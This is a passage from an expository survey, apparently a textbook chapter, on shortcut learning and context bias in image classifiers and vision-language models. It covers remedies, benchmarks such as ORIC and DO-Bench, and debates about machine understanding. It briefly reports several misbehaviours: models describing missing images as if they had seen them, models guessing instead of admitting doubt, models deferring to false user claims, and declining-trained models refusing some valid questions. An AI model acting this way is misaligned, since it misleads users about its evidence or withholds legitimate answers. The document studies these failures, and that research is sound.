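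Networks classify waterbirds on land less accurately than landbirds on water partly because about 77% of the training images show landbirds, so defaulting to "landbird" when an image is unclear improves training performance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* treats this imbalance as a second shortcut in the dataset. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore reflect class imbalance as well as reliance on backgrounds.

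Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If L_g is the average loss in group g, training looks for the weights that minimise

max over groups g of L_g

In practice, the method gives each group an importance and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. The two-cue example shows why this should help: if the exceptions as a group counted as much as the ordinary images, the first change to w₂ would be proportional to ½ × 5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the first update would not increase the classifier's reliance on the background.

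The method did little for large networks at first, because they could memorise the training examples in every group. Once the loss is near zero in all four groups, changing which group counts most has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large network weights much more than usual. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. Training takes about as much compute as usual, but someone has to label the background of every training image, and the method works only for shortcuts that people already know about.

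### Changing the reward for large margins

Puli and colleagues proposed losses that need no background labels in training. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network can keep lowering it by becoming more confident about the easy images. The new losses fall only up to a chosen margin and then rise. One version adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score.

This encourages the network to give every image about the same margin. In the two-cue example, an ordinary image has a margin of w₁ + 5w₂ and an exception has a margin of w₁ − 5w₂. These are equal only if w₂ is zero, which means the model doesn't use the background.

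On Waterbirds, four versions of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% when the researchers used background labels on a separate validation set to choose the training settings. When they chose the settings without background labels, accuracy rose from 69.1% for the ordinary network to between 74.5% and 78.7% for the four versions. A pass through the training data took no longer than usual, whereas two competing methods, which first train one network to find likely exceptions and then train another, took six and eight times as long on average.

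The gains are consistent with the margin explanation, but they are modest and come from only two training runs per method. Training settings also affect the results. In a hair-colour recognition task where gender was the shortcut, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights moved the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Comparing remedies' scores across papers is therefore risky. Ordinary training gives a worst-group accuracy of 12.5% in the language-guidance study and 70.8% here, so differences in set-up can be larger than the effect of a remedy.

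### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on exceptions may never have learned to recognise the bird, or it may have learned to but given the bird too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson investigated this using little computation. They trained a network as usual, froze everything except the final linear layer, and fitted a new final layer on a small set of images. All four groups were equally common in this set, so the background no longer predicted the label.

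On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to about 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. The method needs background labels for the balanced set but not for the main training data. Retraining the last layer of a large ImageNet network took minutes on a single graphics processor and reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds and textures.

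The new layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so those features must have contained enough information to identify most of the birds. Shah and colleagues tested for simplicity bias by changing half of each picture and measuring the effect on the network's scores. This test can't detect information that the last layer ignores. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar stacked pictures and could often recover the more complex half from their features, even when the networks' answers followed the simple half.

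The Waterbirds result doesn't establish that a network learns bird features despite the shortcut. The networks normally start from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird species. The bird features may have come from ImageNet, and training on Waterbirds may only have taught the networks to favour the background. A fairer test would start from random weights, although 4,795 images are few for learning to recognise birds from scratch.

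If worst-group accuracy stays low even after retraining on a large enough balanced set, earlier layers have probably discarded the object cue or mixed it with the background.

### Cutting out the object before classifying it

Another approach leaves the classifier's training unchanged and removes the background when the classifier is used. Rubinstein and colleagues, whose cut-outs on plain grey reduced CLIP's losses on CounterAnimal, turned this into a general method. A segmentation model outlines all the regions in the picture, and the system passes a cut-out of each one to the classifier. A separate rule then selects the region that contains the object to be named, for example the one that the classifier labels most confidently.

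Cutting the object out of its background, like retraining the last layer, tests whether a classifier has learned anything besides backgrounds. On ImageNet-9, this method raised CLIP's accuracy by about three points when the correct label helped choose the region, so some of CLIP's errors came from the surroundings rather than an inability to recognise the object. Choosing the region is harder without the label, because outlining a bird, a branch and a boat in a picture doesn't show which one the label refers to.

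The method needs no background labels and no retraining of the classifier, but it needs a segmentation model, which other people have usually trained on a very large number of outlined objects. Each run also takes more computation, because a picture with 20 regions requires 20 classifications as well as the segmentation. The method also discards useful context, such as the bus around the face in Ningbo.

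### Classifying with a generative model

The classifiers discussed so far learn only what separates the labels. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a model can pick any feature that is sufficient for this, without learning what typical examples look like. A generative classifier learns how likely each picture is for each label, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

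This changes the outcome of the two-cue example. Suppose, more realistically, that the object cue is wrong in one image in 1,000, independently of the background. A waterbird's object cue then appears with a land background in 0.999 × 0.05, or about 5%, of waterbird images and in 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.1%, of landbird images. If both classes are equally common, an image with this combination is about 53 times as likely to show a waterbird as a landbird.

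The background's strength of 5 does not affect this calculation, because multiplying a cue by 5 changes its values but not how often each value occurs with each label. A model that learned these probabilities accurately would weigh the cues only by their reliability.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Alexander Li and colleagues put this into practice, using diffusion models for images. To classify a picture, they add noise to it and have the model predict that noise once for each possible label. They repeat this with different amounts of noise and choose the label that gives the smallest average error. They reported the best results at the time on five standard image or text tests, without using background labels, special distortions of the training data or knowledge of the shortcut.

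The main drawback is that each answer takes much more computation than an ordinary classifier's single pass through the model. If 100 noisy copies are enough, choosing between two labels takes 200 passes, and choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels takes 100,000.

Generative classifiers use context too. If the object cue in the example were right only 90% of the time, the odds for the same picture would be 9/19, and the model would answer "landbird". That would be the best answer for pictures like those in training, but it could be wrong elsewhere. A real diffusion model also approximates the probabilities rather than computing them exactly. Its error is an average over the whole picture, so small mistakes in modelling a large background could outweigh accurate modelling of a small bird.

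### A training diet modelled on infant vision

If cues available early in training gain a lasting advantage, making surface detail hard to see at first should leave a network more reliant on shape, even after the detail returns. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested such a training schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. The researchers collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training pictures.

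At each simulated age, the method blurs the picture, mixes it with a grey version and removes its faintest patterns. To remove these patterns, it breaks the picture down into waves of different widths and sets every wave below a certain strength to zero. This threshold falls as the simulated age increases. All tests use normal, sharp pictures.

The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. An ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version had a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy. The strongest version, in which the simulated age advances by only one month per pass through the training data, had a shape bias of 90%.

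Shape bias alone can mislead, so a more informative test uses scenes whose parts form a larger shape, such as a forest in the shape of a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised pictures did so in 14.3%. The network with the strongest diet reached only 36.2%, on a task the researchers describe as effortless for people. It also named the scene in only 20.1% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for other models.

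In a further experiment, the network received the same alterations in random order instead of by age. It made fewer choices based on shape, especially in the middle and later parts of training, so the order of the pictures matters as well as their variety. When the alterations followed age order, a strong shape bias appeared by a simulated age of about 20 months, or ten passes through the data, and stayed fairly stable as the pictures became sharper. We would expect this if early learning is slow to undo.

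In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues applied the three changes separately. Blur raised the shape bias only from 34% to 41%, while the contrast change raised it to 73%. Blurring removes fine detail but can leave faint, coarse patterns, such as the mottling of a lawn. The contrast change removes faint patterns of any size and keeps strong ones, which tend to mark the outlines of large objects. A cue's availability therefore depends on its contrast as well as its size, and removing only fine detail may leave other texture cues in place.

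The diet needs no extra labels and no change to the network. The researchers trained each model for 300 passes through the training data on two high-end graphics processors, and the method took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. It also worked with eight other architectures, including vision transformers. But blurring and fading a picture affects both the object and the background, and a lake is still recognisable as a large blue area after losing most of its detail. The diet makes fine and faint textures harder to use, but it doesn't similarly limit the use of large, plain backgrounds.

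## Do vision-language models still fail when the context is unusual?

A VLM can use the surroundings in a picture, as a classifier does, and also what its language model has learned from text. Both usually help, since a computer mouse tends to lie near a keyboard and chickens have two legs. But if a picture shows a train in an office or a chicken with three legs, these expectations favour the wrong answer.

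### How expectations can outweigh the object

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, study questions such as "Is there a train in the image?" They divide the picture into the region that contains the object and the context around it, and treat the answer as an estimate of P(yes | question, region, context). If we simplify by assuming that the region, the scene and any accompanying text are independent evidence, they combine by multiplication, as the dumbbell and the arm did:

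odds of "yes" = odds from the region × factor from the scene × factor from the text

Suppose an office setting makes a train 50 times less likely and the text favours neither answer. A large, sharp toy train might give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour, so the combined odds are 20 to 1 and the model answers "yes". A small, blurred one might give odds of only 5 to 1, so the combined odds are 1 to 10 and the model wrongly answers "no".

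The model can also make the opposite error and report a ball on a baseball field that has none. If an unclear patch of grass gives odds of 3 to 1 against a ball, and the field multiplies the odds of a ball by 15, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour.

Scoring rules may make this worse. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt, so a model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by guessing. Li and colleagues draw on a theory that models learn to guess from such scoring. When the region is unclear, the model bases its guess on the context.

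### ORIC's pilot: the same pictures with different questions

In a pilot study, Li and colleagues took 25 "yes" questions and 25 "no" questions from POPE, a standard test of whether VLMs report objects that aren't there. They kept each picture and its correct answer but changed the object in the question. For a picture of a baseball field with both a baseball bat and a vehicle in it, they asked about the vehicle instead of the bat. For a picture of a field with a cow but no truck or sheep, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck.

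Their main measure is macro F1. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculate F1 for "no" in the same way and average the two. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, random guessing scores about 50, and answering "no" every time scores 33.

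GPT-5's macro F1 fell from 100 on the original questions to about 61 on the changed ones. Three open models fell from 96–98 to about 58. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the pilot has only 50 questions of each kind, so a score near 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points and could still be the result of guessing.

Visual difficulty may still explain some of the fall. Li and colleagues argue that it can't, because the pictures are identical, but the questions are about different objects, and a vehicle in the distance may be harder to see than a bat in a player's hands. The original questions were also unusually easy. GPT-5 scored 100 on them but 88.6 on the full POPE test.

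### The full benchmark

ORIC-Bench has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of images with labelled objects. For questions whose correct answer is "yes", the researchers considered only the objects that took up less space in each picture. They gave GPT-5 a written list of the larger objects and asked whether a smaller one would be there too. If GPT-5 answered "no", the smaller object became a candidate for a question.

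The "no" questions ask about absent objects that tend to suit the scene. These objects were chosen by using CLIP to find the other photograph most similar to the original, then picking the objects absent from the original whose names best matched that similar photograph.

The researchers tested 18 VLMs and two object detectors. The table gives results for some of them, taken from the paper's 2026 revision. GPT-5 is the August 2025 version, and its last figure is approximate because the published totals don't quite agree.

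| Model | POPE, macro F1 | ORIC-Bench, macro F1 | Present objects missed (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29 | about 12 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 28 | 18 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.8 | 18 | 31 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62 | 8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector | 85.0 | 72.5 | 8 | 45 |

GPT-5's score drops 10 points between the two tests, a much smaller drop than in the pilot. The models also fail in different ways. GLM-4v-9B misses most of the unexpected objects but rarely reports one that isn't there, while Grounding DINO finds nearly all of them but also reports almost half of the objects that are absent.

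Object size explains some of the difference between the tests. Small objects make up 45% of the objects in ORIC-Bench but 28% in POPE. GPT-5 found about 88% of the present objects in POPE and about 71% in ORIC-Bench. If its accuracy for each size had been the same in both tests, ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes would have lowered its score only to about 85%, so most of the drop has another cause. Unusual context is the obvious candidate, although objects of similar size can still differ in how much of them is visible.

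GPT-5 may also have scored lower because it helped choose the questions. The "yes" questions are about objects that GPT-5 didn't predict from a written list, and other models may predict different objects. When the researchers checked 300 questions by hand, they found errors in only 2% but judged the conflict between object and context borderline in another 42%.

### Training on 600 unusual examples

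Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 "yes" and 300 "no" questions of the same kind, using different photographs. For each question, the model generated eight answers with written reasoning. An answer earned one point if it was correct and another if it followed the required format. The training method compared each answer's reward r_i with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

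advantage_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If all eight answers have the right format and six are correct, the correct answers earn 2 points each and the wrong ones earn 1. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

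Training raised macro F1 on ORIC-Bench from 79.6 to 82.8, mostly because the model reported fewer objects that weren't there. It reported 10% of absent objects, down from 15%, but still missed 24% of present objects, down from 25%. Training therefore reduced false reports of expected objects but barely improved the detection of unexpected ones.

The fine-tuned model also gained three points on AMBER, a test that includes questions about attributes and relations, and less than half a point on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions. Each comparison used only 200 questions, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. Fine-tuning another copy on 600 ordinary questions would show how much the unusual context contributed.

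### Varying how well an object fits

ORIC sorts objects into expected and unexpected, but an object can also fit a scene moderately well. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each photograph with others that suited the scene well, moderately or badly. For example, a large piece of ham might replace a laptop in an office. As a control, they replaced objects with new ones of the same kind, such as one laptop with another. They asked six open VLMs, none with more than about 7 billion weights, to name the object inside a marked box.

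The models named about 80% of the objects correctly in both the original and the control pictures, so the editing alone did little harm. When a different object replaced the original, accuracy was about 50% if the new object suited the scene well and about 40% if it suited the scene moderately or badly. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the object, and only about 10 points came from how well it fitted the scene. The new objects may have been harder to name. The scoring was also inconsistent, since it accepted "car door" for a car but not "police car".

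Merlo and colleagues also covered parts of the pictures with random noise. Moderate noise on the object reduced accuracy to about 50% in the original and control pictures and to nearly zero in the others. In an office, a hidden laptop is much easier to guess than a hidden ham. Noise on the surroundings instead raised accuracy on badly fitting objects, and stronger noise raised it further, which suggests that the scene had been misleading the models. But noise everywhere outside the object's box also marks the object's position, and moderate noise there improved accuracy on well-fitting objects too.

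In LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest of the six models, attention to the object was strongest in the middle layers. The model attended more to objects that didn't fit the scene, even when it named them wrongly. It showed similar patterns on VISIONS, a set of photographs of real objects in rooms, so the image editing can't be the whole explanation. The model's features seem to reflect that something is out of place, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will name it correctly.

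### Animals with an extra leg

Expectations can also concern the object itself. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece. They asked five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count the changed parts, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

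All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and they gave the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog, 76% of the time. Accuracy was 2% for legs and 26% for chess pieces. The 17% average includes optical illusions that the researchers had left unchanged. Counting only the changed illusions would lower it to about 13%.

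VLMs fail partly because counting is hard for them. Models specially trained to count scored 36%, and people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. But poor counting alone would produce many different wrong numbers, and these models mostly gave the expected one.

The models' image encoders seem to detect the extra legs. A linear probe on their features reached 95% accuracy on leg counting, though a probe trained on edited pictures might also detect traces of the editing. As with the probes for figure and ground, the features can contain information that doesn't determine the model's answer. Vo and colleagues suggest that the language model's learned associations override this information.

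Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Accuracy rose by only 21 points while expected answers fell by 41, so many of the remaining answers were probably wrong in some other way, since removing the cue for the expected answer doesn't make a model able to count.

Knowledge from text can't explain every error. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The grids were new, so the models could not have memorised the right numbers, but they counted the marks in the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time. In 43% of cases, they gave the number that fitted the surrounding pattern.

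### When a written word competes with a colour

A picture can contain text that conflicts with its other contents. In the Stroop test, a psychological task from 1935, people see a colour word such as "RED" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. The word slows them down and causes mistakes. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave this test to CLIP and several older open VLMs.

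When a colour word appeared in ink of a different colour, CLIP matched the picture to the right word 98% of the time but to the right ink colour only about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters into meaningless words, CLIP matched the ink colour about 78% of the time. CLIP could therefore detect the colour, but a readable colour word usually outweighed it.

The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM from 2024, depended heavily on the wording of the question. In pictures where the word conflicted with the ink color, the model named the color correctly 31% of the time when the researchers told it to ignore the word, and 60% of the time when a shorter question didn't mention the word. Across further versions of the question, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A single prompt can therefore give a very misleading estimate of how strongly text affects a model.

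### How newer models did in 2026

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested more recent models in *DO-Bench*, published in April 2026. They generated 124 scenes, each with an unusual object off to one side, and edited an expected object out of each scene. They asked the models whether each object was present, first without comment and then after statements of increasing certainty, such as "I am certain there is no object in the image". For the absent object, the statements were meant to encourage a false "yes".

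To measure resistance to misleading text, they recorded the error rates e₀ to e₃ at the four levels, from no comment to the most certain statement, and calculated an average:

average error = (e₀/2 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃/2) / 3

If a model misses 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of present objects at the four levels, its average miss rate is 25%. If it also reports 5% of absent objects as present at every level, its average false-report rate is 5%. The resistance score is 100 minus the mean of these two averages, or 85.

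All values in the table are percentages except the resistance score. The close-up views show the unusual object alone or with its immediate neighbours, and come without misleading text.

| Model, tested by April 2026 | Overall accuracy | Present objects found | Found in close-up views | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 88.5 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
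| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.4 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 37.7 | 37.5 | 67.9 | 21.8 |

The three commercial models did much better than the open ones but still got more than one question in ten wrong. Gemini found the largest number of unusual objects, but about 9% of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2. The published figures also imply that different models got slightly different mixes of questions, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

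We can't tell from these results whether GPT-5.2 improved on the GPT-5 that Li and colleagues tested, because the questions differ. Most *DO-Bench* questions about whole scenes also include a false statement from the user, so the errors may come from deferring to the user as well as from expectations about the scene. Even in close-up views without such statements, GPT-5.2 missed about one object in eight, though some of these may have been hard to recognise in any setting. The makers of all three commercial models have since released newer ones, which may score differently.

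### Do reasoning, zooming and cropping help?

Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering didn't improve its macro F1 on ORIC-Bench, which was 78.5 with the instruction and 79.6 without it. Reasoning in words may add little if the visual features the model starts from barely represent the object.

Vo and colleagues found that, on some of their altered pictures, the accuracy of reasoning models rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to overthinking. But models may reason for longer when a picture is harder, which would lower the accuracy of answers with longer reasoning even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

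Tools for zooming and cropping raised o4-mini's accuracy from 23% to 25%. It used them for 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent on them. The gain may therefore have been small mostly because the model relied on prior expectations, such as a dog having four legs, and answered without zooming in to check.

Cropping works better when the object's location is already known. In *DO-Bench*, most models missed fewer unusual objects in the close-up views than in the whole scene, but the researchers knew where the object was. A model that has missed an object has to find it before it can crop the picture. The cut-out method for CLIP had the same problem on ImageNet-9.

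Close-ups also don't remove the influence of text. Wang and colleagues tested InternVL2.5 models on all three views with each level of misleading text. Cropping reduced misses at every level, but stronger statements still increased misses in every view. Multiplying the odds predicts roughly this pattern, because a clearer region raises the odds without changing the factor by which the text multiplies them.

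### High scores without the right evidence

If a model's expectations cause errors in unusual pictures, they should also produce correct answers in ordinary ones, even when the model has not detected the object. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open VLMs by removing information from pictures while keeping the questions the same.

On POPE, blacking out three quarters of the picture lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy only from 96% to 81%. With no picture, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The models need the image for these questions, but often only a small part of it.

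Lan and colleagues then removed the object itself. The table shows how often three of the models still answered "yes" when asked whether it was there.

| Model | Original picture (%) | Object blacked out (%) | Whole box around it blacked out (%) | Different object in its place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

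The second column overstates the role of the scene, because blacking out an object leaves its silhouette, which may be enough to recognise a baseball glove. A black box hides the outline, but the object could still be behind it, so "yes" could be a reasonable guess. The last column is the best evidence because another object is plainly visible in the original's place. The models still reported the original object in between 27% and 63% of cases, an answer that would be correct only if the picture contained a second one.

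The models rarely expressed doubt. When the researchers removed the picture and offered "unknown" as an answer, six of the seven never chose it.

Models can answer many questions in some vision benchmarks without seeing the pictures. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from six well-known tests without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing pictures in detail, as if they had received them.

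This percentage includes lucky guesses. On questions with four choices, a model that scores 80% with the picture and 60% without it keeps 75% of its accuracy. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the model keeps only 35 of the 55 points it scored above chance, or 64%. Medical questions may also include a written case history, which the model can legitimately use.

In a stronger demonstration, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading VLM they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. During training, the model could learn patterns in the questions that the radiologists had no reason to know, so the result shows a flaw in the benchmark rather than skill in reading X-rays.

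A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the object. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly from the object itself and follows expectations for the rest. If expectations are right 90% of the time in ordinary pictures and 10% of the time in unusual ones, the model scores 97% on ordinary pictures and 73% on unusual ones, and only the latter is close to the 70%. ORIC-Bench and the altered animals are informative because following expectations earns few points on them too.

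Vision-language models can learn to withhold an answer when the evidence is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten open models to do this and tested them with blank or wrong images. Before training, they answered as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of these cases, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. The remaining errors involved wrong images of the expected type, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also refused to answer some questions about valid images.

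## Do these errors show a lack of understanding?

A model that still reports an object after someone has replaced it seems not to understand the picture, but whether that is true depends on what "understand" means. Understanding includes at least four narrower abilities, and experiments can test each one.

| Ability | Test on the workshop photograph | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the label when irrelevant things change | Replace the shelves with a garden; the answer should stay "screwdriver" | Swapped backgrounds and textures |
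| Changing the label when relevant things change | Put a pencil in the woman's hand instead; the answer should change | Replaced objects, visual anagrams, animals with extra legs |
| Answering questions about relations | Ask whether she is holding the screwdriver or it is lying on the bench | Pairs of pictures with the same objects in different relations |
| Handling new combinations | Show a screwdriver in a flowerpot, if no training picture did | Tests that keep some pairings of object and setting out of training |

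The first two abilities need testing together. A program that answers "screwdriver" to every picture is still right when the shelves change, but wrong when a pencil replaces the screwdriver. Researchers can avoid rewarding such a program by showing pictures in pairs and giving credit only when both answers are right, as in the visual anagram test.

An ordinary classifier can't answer questions about relations because it has no labels for them, such as "held". It would fail a test of relations even if its features encoded them, so researchers have to train a new output or use a vision-language model.

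We can test whether a model can recombine what it has learned by showing it new pairings of familiar tools and settings. For example, 20 tools and 20 settings make 400 pairings. The model could be trained on 360 of these, including every tool and every setting, and tested on the other 40. The test should require it to name both the tool and the setting, since a model that ignores settings could get the tool right every time.

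### Captions that name the objects and miss the event

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes pattern recognition, which is finding features that predict a label, from model-building, which is working out what caused an observation. Model-building lets a person explain the observation, imagine alternatives and plan. On this view, people understand a scene by composing a story about the physical forces at work and what anyone in the scene wants.

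Lake and colleagues show three captions by a 2015 network as examples of perception without a causal account of the scene. The captions describe a woman on horseback, a plane "parked on the tarmac" and some people on a beach. The second photograph shows a passenger plane tipping over an elevated road in Taipei, moments before it crashed. Lake and colleagues say that such networks often name the main objects correctly but miss the forces, mental states and causal relations.

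The word "parked" misstates a relation rather than just omitting it. But three chosen examples don't establish an error rate, and a captioning network tends to produce familiar phrases, so it may have detected something unusual and still produced "parked". Such a network can assign a probability to any sentence, so researchers could compare the probabilities of "an airplane is crashing" and "an airplane is parked" for this picture and for one of an ordinary airport. If "crashing" were much more probable relative to "parked" for the crash picture than for the ordinary one, the network would have detected something that its caption left out.

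Lake and colleagues also offer evidence that model-building can work. Their program for handwritten characters represents each character as a procedure for drawing it, made of strokes and the relations between them. After seeing one example of a new character, the program could recognise further examples about as well as people could, and better than the CNNs tested against it. ImageNet, by contrast, supplies hundreds or thousands of examples per category. But the researchers built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes, and nobody has an equally compact description of what makes up a photograph of a workshop.

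In a 2018 New York Times essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI systems make unhumanlike errors because they don't understand their inputs as people do. She called this the "barrier of meaning," a phrase she borrowed from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In a 2019 book, she described a network that her student had trained to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. The network had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs. This example explains how that network got its answers, but it can't show that networks in general can't learn what animals look like.

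### Does good prediction show human-like vision?

Some researchers think that networks see much as people do, because the networks' features predict brain recordings and human errors better than other models do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that such predictions don't show which visual features produced them.

One widely used image set contains six categories. One of these is faces, which resemble each other in shape, colour and texture. Suppose a brain area responds to the shape of faces and a network responds only to skin texture. Both would group the faces together, so the network would predict the brain area's responses well while using a different cue.

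A controlled experiment could separate the effects of texture and shape by changing only the texture. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by their similarity to primate vision, includes a study that makes such changes, but it averages the study's results across conditions. Bowers and colleagues reviewed psychological experiments on vision and concluded that networks account for almost none of the findings.

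This argument is mainly about how closely networks resemble brains. A machine could have all four abilities in the table and still work quite unlike a brain, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. But the argument does remove one reason for crediting networks with understanding, which is that they predict human responses to ordinary pictures.

### When a failure hides what a system knows

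Firestone (2020) warns in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* against inferring too much from failures. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers still make mistakes. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate "swim".

Psychologists use the distinction to compare different minds. Babies know something about gravity even though their clumsy hands drop toys, because they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. By contrast, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, whose vocal tract was unsuited to speech, and he still failed to learn its grammar. This made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar, not just the ability to speak.

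Firestone proposes similar adjustments for machines, such as giving a network human limits. Some changes that make a network mislabel a picture are smaller than the steps between colours on an ordinary screen, so they may never reach a person's eye. When researchers looked for changes that would fool networks viewing pictures through a simulated retina, a cat altered to look like a dog to the networks also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

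Researchers can also test people under a network's constraints. A CNN has to choose from its list of labels, and CNNs label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which nobody would say unprompted. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the participants agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The result is modest, but it shows that the networks' answers were less arbitrary than they looked.

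Fairer conditions can also shrink a difference between people and networks without removing it. Hermann (2022) reports in *Understanding feature use divergences between human and machine vision* that people who saw pictures only briefly still preferred shape to texture, but texture affected their answers more than earlier studies had suggested. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, published in January 2026, applies similar controls. People saw each picture for 50 or 200 milliseconds, then a mask to limit further processing, and chose from the same ten categories as the networks.

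Researchers can also judge a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". People use context too, and an unsuitable setting can mislead them, so a machine can be affected by backgrounds and still match human vision.

### Did the network know it already?

Firestone's argument is weaker where the evidence comes from retraining. He cites the CNNs that acquired a shape bias after training on Stylized-ImageNet and concludes that CNNs could classify by shape all along, but their usual training didn't require it. This is true of CNNs as a type of network, but it doesn't show that the standard ResNet-50 could already do so. Firestone's own example of missing competence is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin. That person could learn Mandarin, but this doesn't mean they know it now.

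Probes on frozen features, like those that found shape in ResNet-50 and figure-ground signals in ViTs, are better evidence about what a particular network has learned. But a probe also learns from its own training examples, and the network may use little of what the probe finds.

A failure has at least three possible explanations. The network may use the relevant information but lack a suitable way to answer, it may contain the information but give it too little weight, or it may not have the information at all. A better answer format fixes only the first problem.

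*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction between performance and competence to language models. The distinction also matters for VLMs, since a probe could detect extra legs that the models failed to count. The visual information was present, but that doesn't help a person who relies on the model's answer.

### Three comparisons that changed under closer testing

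Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined several such comparisons in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. One concerned how much of a picture people need to recognise an object. In an earlier study, researchers had cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer tell what they showed. Just past the smallest recognisable crop, human accuracy fell by an average of 71 percentage points, while machine accuracy on the same crops fell by 14. This difference seemed to show that people use features that machines lack.

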